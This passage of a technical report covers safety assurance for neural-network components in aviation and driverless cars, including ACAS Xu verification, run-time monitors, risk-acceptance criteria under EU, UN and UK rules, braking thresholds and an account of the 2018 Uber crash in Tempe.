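Even 186 proofs would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions, because a network could command a turn when the intruder is ahead, as the property requires, and then reverse it a few seconds later. Bak and Tran therefore analysed whole encounters. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

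The researchers worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the command that led to the near-collision. They repeated this step until no earlier position remained or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft got that far apart, the researchers had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed each dangerous path on the original networks without rounding.

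The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the slower aircraft could not get out of the way. In a more troubling case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only at certain speeds. One proof allowed the intruder any speed in the system's range but required the protected aircraft to fly at about 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner cruises. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found a near-collision with the original networks when the protected aircraft flew at 571 knots. Another proof covered only one pair of slow speeds, about 118 knots for the protected aircraft and 110 for the intruder.

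Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million on average when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only about one per 21 million when the aircraft started at different heights and converged.

### Falling back on the table

A safety net uses the original table to correct the networks. The developer runs each network on every point in the table and compares its advisory with the correct one. Wherever they differ, the developer stores the point and the correct advisory in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

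Other researchers proposed the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published the first open version, built for two simplified systems, one that commands turns and one that commands climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
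| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advisory as the original table at every point in the table, however poor the networks are. A worse network only makes the safety net larger. This guarantee is stronger than any accuracy score, but it has three limits. First, it covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft fly between them. The software rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original system blends the scores of neighbouring points. The 2021 version includes a proof that the two agree across the gaps, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same height. Second, the safety net reproduces any mistakes in the original table. Third, it cannot correct a wrong position from a sensor.

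The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the much more detailed ACAS Xu table, which needs 4 GiB. A plain list of the best advisory at each point, at one byte per point, would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB for the simplified systems, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues expect more compact storage to shrink the larger system to about 20 MiB. They also caution that the full ACAS X systems have far more points, so the study demonstrates a method of guaranteeing correct outputs but does not establish how much memory it would save in a real aircraft.

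The method needs a complete table of right answers, which doesn't exist for camera images. There are 256¹²²⁸⁸ possible colour images of just 64 by 64 pixels.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

In 2026, verifiers can handle some networks with more than 100 million weights, but only for narrow questions. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The best tool completed all 18 checks on it, proving each time that small changes to certain pixels could not change the label.

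However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million weights, most of them restricted to +1 or −1 to save computing power. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and the best one found counterexamples to 36. On a simplified object detector that received images of only 52 by 52 pixels, the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that the detector still find the object after slight changes to the image.

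Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classified only 57% of ordinary test images correctly. A verifier could guarantee the right answer for 35% of the images even if each colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

When verifying a network that steers by camera, engineers can sometimes replace pixels with a simpler description of the scene. For a taxiing aircraft, researchers joined the steering network to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. This reduced the verifier's inputs from thousands of pixels to four numbers, and nine tools completed all 60 checks. The proofs apply to the generated images, so they provide little evidence of how the steering network would handle a real puddle or shadow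 that the generator never produces.

Verifiers are software, so they can contain mistakes too. The winning tool gave one wrong answer in the main competition, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### When stopping is not safe

When a driverless car cannot continue, its backup normally brings it to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible reasons, including a sensor fault, a lost radio connection, a local fog bank and interference by a passenger. They stress that this condition is only the least risky one available at the time and may still be dangerous.

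If fog blinds a car's sensors on a motorway and the car stops in its lane, another vehicle may hit it from behind. Suppose a driver behind is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) and can see only 80 metres in the same fog. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs 120 metres to stop, and will hit the stationary car at about 49 mph. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit would probably be safer, but the car can do that only if it still has enough working sensors, computing power and electricity. Designers therefore have to protect those resources from the original fault.

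Moving can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi tried to pull over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

Kröger and Brettin found that European rules cover reaching a minimal risk condition in much more detail than leaving it. EU rules allow a car to leave the condition once its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone, while an ISO standard always requires a person to be involved. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the car cannot move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may drive it away, so a car with no driver there may have to wait in the lane.

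Steering can sometimes prevent a collision that braking cannot. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions and reduced the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h. But the team assumed the car had correctly detected the hazard. Swerving for a false alarm could put the car in the path of real traffic, so a backup that steers needs better perception than one that only brakes.

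An aeroplane can't pull over and stop like a car, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. If a camera-based landing aid fails during an approach, the backup can make the aircraft climb away and try again with other instruments. After a more serious failure, the backup has to fly the aircraft to a suitable runway and land it. An aircraft that can hover has more places to land, but its battery limits how long it can look for one.

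An aircraft's backup therefore has to work for much longer. If a backup fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about one in 9 million during a four-second emergency stop and about one in 13,000 during a 45-minute diversion. The aircraft also has to keep enough fuel or charge for the diversion throughout the flight, so its recoverable region depends on energy and nearby runways as well as speed and distance.

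### Shared blind spots

The main objection to run-time assurance is that a monitor often relies on the same perception as the component it checks. In the braking example, the monitor needs the distance to the lorry. If that distance comes from a learned detector that has missed the lorry, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and approve the command. Even if the monitor's logic is formally verified, the proof applies only when the inputs are correct.

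One option is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. For example, a lidar check can look for anything solid in the car's path without identifying it as a lorry, a child or an unfamiliar type of wheelchair. The drawback is more false alarms, for example from steam or spray.

The monitor's average performance is a poor measure of how much it helps. What matters is how often it fails in the cases the learned component gets wrong:

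P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the network misses)

Suppose the network misses one hazard in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1% of all hazards. If their errors were independent, both would miss one hazard in a million. But the network's misses may be mostly small, dark or partly hidden objects, which are also hard to detect with lidar. If the monitor misses 30% of the hazards that the network misses, both will miss about one hazard in 33,000. Developers should therefore test the monitor on the network's known failures as well as on ordinary scenes.

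*Certified Control* proposes that the main controller supply evidence with each command, such as the lidar points that show the lane is clear. The monitor then only has to check the evidence, which takes much simpler software than finding it. This protects against errors in the learned software but not against false lidar readings.

A monitor can also check for conditions in which perception tends to fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. An environmental guard might slow the car in fog, and a health guard might react to a dirty lens. Out-of-distribution detection could also warn of unfamiliar images, though it misses many.

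Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend listing "defeaters", specific reasons a safety claim might be false. For the claim that a monitor is independent, the list could include a shared power supply, clock, map, calibration or set of training images. The developer then has to remove each shared element or show that its failure would be harmless.

Independent sensors do not help when the hazard is hidden from all of them, as the girl in Santa Monica was by the SUV. A monitor can then only reduce the danger by limiting the car's speed, and it has to do so every time a large vehicle blocks the view, even though there is usually nobody behind it.

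## How much risk is acceptable?

A monitor could limit a driverless car to walking pace beside every parked van, but few people would ride in it. Any useful vehicle carries some risk, so developers and regulators need an acceptance criterion, a rule or number for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Deaths per mile and deaths per hour

Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, while aviation counts accidents per flight hour. On American roads, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 30 mph, this becomes:

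(1.2 deaths ÷ 100 million miles) × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours

The result depends on the assumed speed. At 60 mph, the same death rate per mile would give 7.2 deaths per 10 million hours.

### Five acceptance criteria

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has 3 deaths per 10 million hours, on streets where human drivers have 3.6. Some criteria would allow this fleet to operate and others would not.

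Positive risk balance requires automated driving to do less harm than human driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a 2017 German government ethics commission and notes that the German car industry has relied on it since. The fleet meets this requirement because 3 is less than 3.6, and it would still do so if every person it killed were a pedestrian.

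GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". Railway engineers developed it to compare a new system with the one it replaces. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes both GAMAB and positive risk balance as ways of using a risk estimate. For the first driverless taxis, the two give the same answer, because the existing system is human driving. Once another driverless fleet has reached 2 deaths per 10 million hours, a new fleet with 3 could fail GAMAB and still be safer than human drivers. Because GAMAB compares overall risk, the new fleet can be worse in construction zones and still pass if it is better elsewhere.

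Minimum endogenous mortality, also from railway engineering, starts from the natural death rate of the healthiest age group, older children and young teenagers. The traditional figure is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. Engineers assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allow each system a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. American road traffic kills about 12 people per 100,000 a year, so human driving would exceed the limit by a factor of about 12.

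Whether the taxi fleet passes depends on how much each person uses it. If all the deaths were passengers travelling alone, the limit for someone who rode for an hour every day would be about 0.27 deaths per 10 million hours, which the fleet would exceed. For someone who rode for 15 minutes a week, the limit would be about 7.7, which even the average human driver would meet.

British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the benefit. Suppose the taxi fleet will drive 15 million hours over its life, with 4.5 expected deaths, and an extra sensor would prevent 1.5 of them. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor is worth £3 million:

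- At a total cost of £2 million, the operator has to fit it.
- At £5 million, the operator probably still has to, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so.
- At £50 million, the operator can refuse.

ALARP alone could permit a dangerous system. If the best available software misread one stop sign in 200 and nobody could improve it at reasonable cost, the risk would be as low as reasonably practicable but still far too high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit, which for members of the public is an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000.

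ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an industry definition under which a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given situation. This definition could permit or forbid the taxi fleet, depending on who makes the judgement. The paper objects that the industry's definitions seem to give developers too much say. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, describe a "translation gap" between society's moral concepts and criteria that engineers can use.

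The criteria can be combined. A regulator could, for example, require a positive risk balance as the minimum and ALARP for any further improvement.

### How aviation sets its limits

Aviation regulators set a limit for each failure condition, and the limit gets stricter as the effect gets worse. For large aeroplanes, the limits are roughly:

| Severity | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
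|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000, for reference only |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

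The American rule states these limits in words, and official guidance adds the numbers. According to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Under the matching European rules, "extremely improbable" means one in a billion, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

A wrong severity rating leads to the wrong limit on a failure's probability. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which made the limit 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic failure. The ban on single points of failure did not apply either, so the software could depend on one angle-of-attack vane. After the two crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA did so in *System Design and Analysis*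 (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988.

Numerical limits on failure probability suit parts that break at a measurable rate, such as pumps. Conventional software does not wear out, so regulators require rigorous development instead of a failure probability. Learned components fit neither approach well, because they have an error rate, but it changes with the input. Suppose a landing network gives a dangerously wrong runway position once in 100,000 flight hours, and any uncaught error would be catastrophic. To meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rest of the aircraft would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of those errors.

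### Where one in a billion came from

The limit began as a rough calculation from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains the first three steps, and the International Federation of Airworthiness gives the fourth:

1. In the 1970s, aircraft had roughly four accidents per million flight hours, from all causes.
2. About 10% of accidents were related to aircraft systems, which made four per 10 million hours.
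3. To improve on that record, the target for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours.
4. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally gave each one a limit of one in a billion.

The 100 was assumed rather than counted. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three accidents per 10 million hours and miss the original target.

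### Why small aircraft get looser limits

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* divides small aeroplanes into four classes. The limits for each catastrophic failure condition are:

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 1 million |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10 million |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100 million |
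| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA derived the Class I limit the same way as the limit for large aircraft, but for simpler aircraft with a worse accident record. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about 10% of these. The FAA assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions and divided that share among them, which gives a limit of one in a million per hour for each.

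The FAA also had a practical reason. Earlier guidance from the US Department of Transportation identifies pilot error as the largest cause of accidents, often because pilots lose track of terrain or weather or have too much to do. Better equipment can help, but only if owners can afford it. Suppose a terrain display would prevent 2.5 fatal accidents per million hours and cause one through its own failures. Requiring the display to be a thousand times more reliable would prevent almost all those failures, but if the higher price kept it out of most light aircraft, more people would die.

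Even small aircraft may have to meet a strict limit. EASA chose one in a billion for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A crash there could kill people on the ground who did not choose to fly.

### Legal standards for driverless cars

The EU, the UN and the UK all use a competent and careful human driver as a reference, but only the EU suggests a number.

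The EU's rule for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, requires them to be free of unreasonable safety risks when compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the current state of technology. A footnote gives an indicative total of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation for market introduction, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking in March and left the footnote unchanged.

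The EU rule also sets minimum performance for particular situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The rule does not apply in California, but it gives a way to judge the Santa Monica collision. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, a reduction of at least 18 km/h, so it came close to the EU minimum and may have met it.

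The UN's new regulation on automated driving requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will not take effect before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries do so. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation should enter into force in roughly a month.

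A draft amendment to the UN's guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard, with no method presumed better than another. Op den Camp and de Gelder regard turning this standard into numbers as an open problem. In one attempt they describe, expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, and researchers use those opinions to work out acceptable ranges for measurements such as following distance. The method has so far been demonstrated only for following another car on a motorway.

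Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles for consultation, covering behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services (Department for Transport, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September (UK government, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

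"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In the US, about 30% of road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. Removing those deaths lowers the baseline from 3.6 to about 2.5 deaths per 10 million hours, assuming that drunk drivers account for little of the total driving time. The hypothetical taxi fleet, with 3 deaths, would pass a comparison with the average driver but not one with sober drivers.

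The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. It argued that early British fleets will be too small to give statistically useful results, that risk varies between types of road, and that collision figures are available only after a vehicle is in service. Assessing how a vehicle drives avoids these problems but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority uses a fairly concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

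### Comparing road and aviation limits

Converted to the same unit, the main figures are:

| Figure | Per 10 million hours | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US roads, at 30 mph | 3.6 | Deaths from all causes |
| UK roads, at 30 mph | 1.6 | Deaths from all causes |
| EU indicative figure | 1 | Deaths, as a total for the automated driving system |
| Aviation target for all systems | 1 | Accidents caused by aircraft systems |
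| Aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 0.01 | One kind of failure |

The UK figure uses the rate that Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 192 million miles.

The EU figure is less than a third of the American death rate but only about 36% below the British one, so it is a much more demanding target in the United States than in Britain. It also becomes stricter as speed rises, because one death per 10 million hours equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles at 30 mph and 0.17 at 60 mph.

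The American road figure isn't directly comparable with aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, though it is 360 times higher. The aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately, while the road figure includes every cause of death. The target for all aircraft systems together is more comparable with road figures, and it equals the EU one. But that target still excludes pilot error and counts accidents instead of deaths, and an airliner accident can kill hundreds of people, while most fatal road crashes kill one.

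### Why beating the average may not be enough

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers overall, but they argue that this is not enough.

Total deaths can fall even as risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians bear a new risk and may get nothing in return. The harm could also fall on people whom society takes particular care to protect, as in another of their examples, where total deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

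Another objection is that good overall safety statistics do not excuse negligent driving. Courts judge a driver's conduct in each case, so someone who kills a person by running a red light cannot use lives saved elsewhere as a defense. Koopman and Widen want to hold computer drivers to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. By this standard, Waymo could not excuse its school bus violations with a low overall crash rate. Companies should also count crashes that were legally someone else's fault when assessing safety. If a fleet brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers hit it from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, it has a safety problem even if the other drivers are legally at fault every time.

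The result also depends on the choice of baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A new driverless car that operates on quiet streets in good weather will look safe beside a national average that includes rural roads, snow and 12-year-old cars. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the EU rule ties its acceptance criteria to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), whereas the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane-keeping does not.

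Newer equipment can also make a poor automated driver look good, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over a certain distance, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it. If the same new car has 90 crashes when the computer drives, the company can truthfully call it 10% safer than the average car, even though switching on the computer increased crashes by 12.5%. Something similar may have happened with a driver-assistance feature. Goodall estimated that, after adjustment, early adopters had 11% more crashes with the feature on than off.

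Regulators have adopted parts of this case. The EU rule forbids a car from prioritizing its occupants' lives over those of people outside. Britain's draft principles would require vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and would compare them with unimpaired drivers in similar places and circumstances.

A strict ban on making any group worse off would be hard to apply, though. Suppose a regulator compares the fleet with human drivers for 20 separate groups, using a test that wrongly shows an increase in risk 5% of the time. Even if no group is worse off, the regulator has a 64% chance of seeing at least one apparent increase (1 − 0.95²⁰). The regulator would have to choose the groups in advance and decide how large an increase matters.

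### The cost of a stricter standard

Every extra requirement can delay a vehicle that would save lives. Koopman and Widen cite the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who popularised the argument for deploying driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. A tenth of American driving accounts for about 4,000 deaths a year, so if such cars could take over that share, a year's delay would lead to about 400 more deaths.

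The UK government used a milder version of this argument when it chose the "careful and competent" standard. It expected a higher standard to go beyond the international rules, slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. Industry respondents added that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way.

Koopman and Widen reply that the benefit is only a forecast at launch, because fatal crashes are too rare for a small fleet to demonstrate a 10% improvement. If the forecast is wrong, today's road users bear the extra risk for the sake of future ones. A cluster of deaths from one bad software update could also damage public trust in the industry and delay the benefits further.

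The argument about delay is strongest against a demand for a large safety margin, such as waiting until cars are several times safer than human drivers. It is weaker against specific rules, such as stopping for school buses, because a regulator can often restrict the unsafe behaviour without stopping the whole service. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars continue on city streets.

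### What level of risk does the public accept?

In surveys, people often want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. Applied to the American average, four to five times as safe means 0.7 to 0.9 deaths per 10 million hours, slightly stricter than the EU's figure, and a hundredfold improvement means 0.036. These ratios are hard for anyone to judge, so the exact values deserve less weight than the general preference for a wide margin.

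British evidence points to a less demanding standard. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* drew on six workshops in three locations. According to the department's summary in the safety consultation, participants moderately supported a "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase ambiguous and preferred to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

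In an earlier government consultation on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against, although people who respond to consultations are not a representative sample. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that driverless cars could meet this one. A survey by the research company DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support.

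Acceptance also depends on whether people choose the risk. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the size of the difference, but the distinction matters for driverless taxis because passengers choose to ride, while pedestrians crossing in front of the car have no say. High ridership is evidence that passengers accept the risk, but not that pedestrians do.

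## How are safety and efficiency traded inside the design?

An acceptance criterion limits a fleet's overall risk, but engineers must still decide how the software handles individual situations, such as whether a car brakes for a faint shape in the road. They do this by setting thresholds, safety distances and cost weights. In choosing these values, they trade safety against speed, comfort and traffic flow, and sometimes one kind of crash against another.

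### When should a car brake?

Suppose the software estimates that a shape ahead has a probability p of being a real hazard. If the car brakes and the road is clear, the false alarm costs C_false. If the car carries on and the hazard is real, the miss costs C_miss. The expected costs are:

braking: (1 − p) × C_false

carrying on: p × C_miss

Braking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which gives the rule:

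brake when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

On an empty street, a needless stop causes little more than a jolt. If missing a person is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the chance that a shape is a person exceeds 0.1%. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless stop could cause a crash. If a miss is only 19 times as bad as a false alarm there, the threshold rises to 5%. If a shape has a 2% chance of being a person, the car should therefore brake on the street but not on the motorway.

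A low threshold causes a lot of needless braking, because roughly 999 in 1,000 shapes with a p of about 0.1% are harmless. The car can reduce this disruption by responding in stages. Lifting off the accelerator is far less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the same rule justifies it at a much lower p, and it gives the sensors more time to gather data.

The rule assumes that braking prevents the harm and that p is accurate, but networks are often overconfident in poor conditions. If the software estimates p at 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%, the car on the empty street will keep going when it should brake.

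### Why needless braking is dangerous

Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres a second (45 mph). The front car brakes at 7 m/s² for a patch of steam. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, but still hits the front car at a closing speed of about 23 mph. With a 40-metre gap, the driver would have stopped in time.

The car in front can't control the gap to the vehicle behind, but a planner that tracks that vehicle can estimate the gap and raise C_false when it is small.

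### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving tests hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise, but the software was driving. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software interpreted her:

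| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
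| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

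The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

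The company's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures do not show how many followed needless braking.

After the one-second delay, another restriction applied. The software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Under the braking rule, this was a mistake, because a collision was almost certain by then, so a false alarm was unlikely, and a slower impact is much less likely to kill. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

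Removing the one-second delay before braking would not have prevented the collision. Judging from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately but kept to the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph, because braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

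The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crossing with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

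With both braking systems held back, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. The software gave her no warning when action suppression began.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars. People are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails, so the operator was a weak safeguard for a system that relied on her to brake in an emergency.

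Uber later removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and kept the Volvo system on. It also changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The company reported no increase in false alarms without action suppression, but its tests by then were limited to 25 mph, so the result might not hold at 45 mph.

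### How much room should a car leave?

Following distance involves a similar choice. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The minimum gap behind another car is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

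- d is the gap, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_f is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, as in the monitor's switching distance for a stopped lorry. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

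Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². If each car is 5 metres long, the number that can pass in one lane per hour is 3,600 × 20 / (d + 5):

| Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,700 |
| 6 m/s² | Stops instantly | 47 m | 1,400 |

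If the design assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap it keeps to the car ahead shrinks from two seconds, the rule many drivers learn, to 1.1 seconds, and the lane can carry about two thirds more cars. A long gap also encourages other drivers to move into it, and the car then has to drop back again.

The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake as hard as assumed. If the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the stopped car in front at about 27 mph. The software could assume weaker braking (a lower b_r) in rain, but it would first have to detect how slippery the road was.

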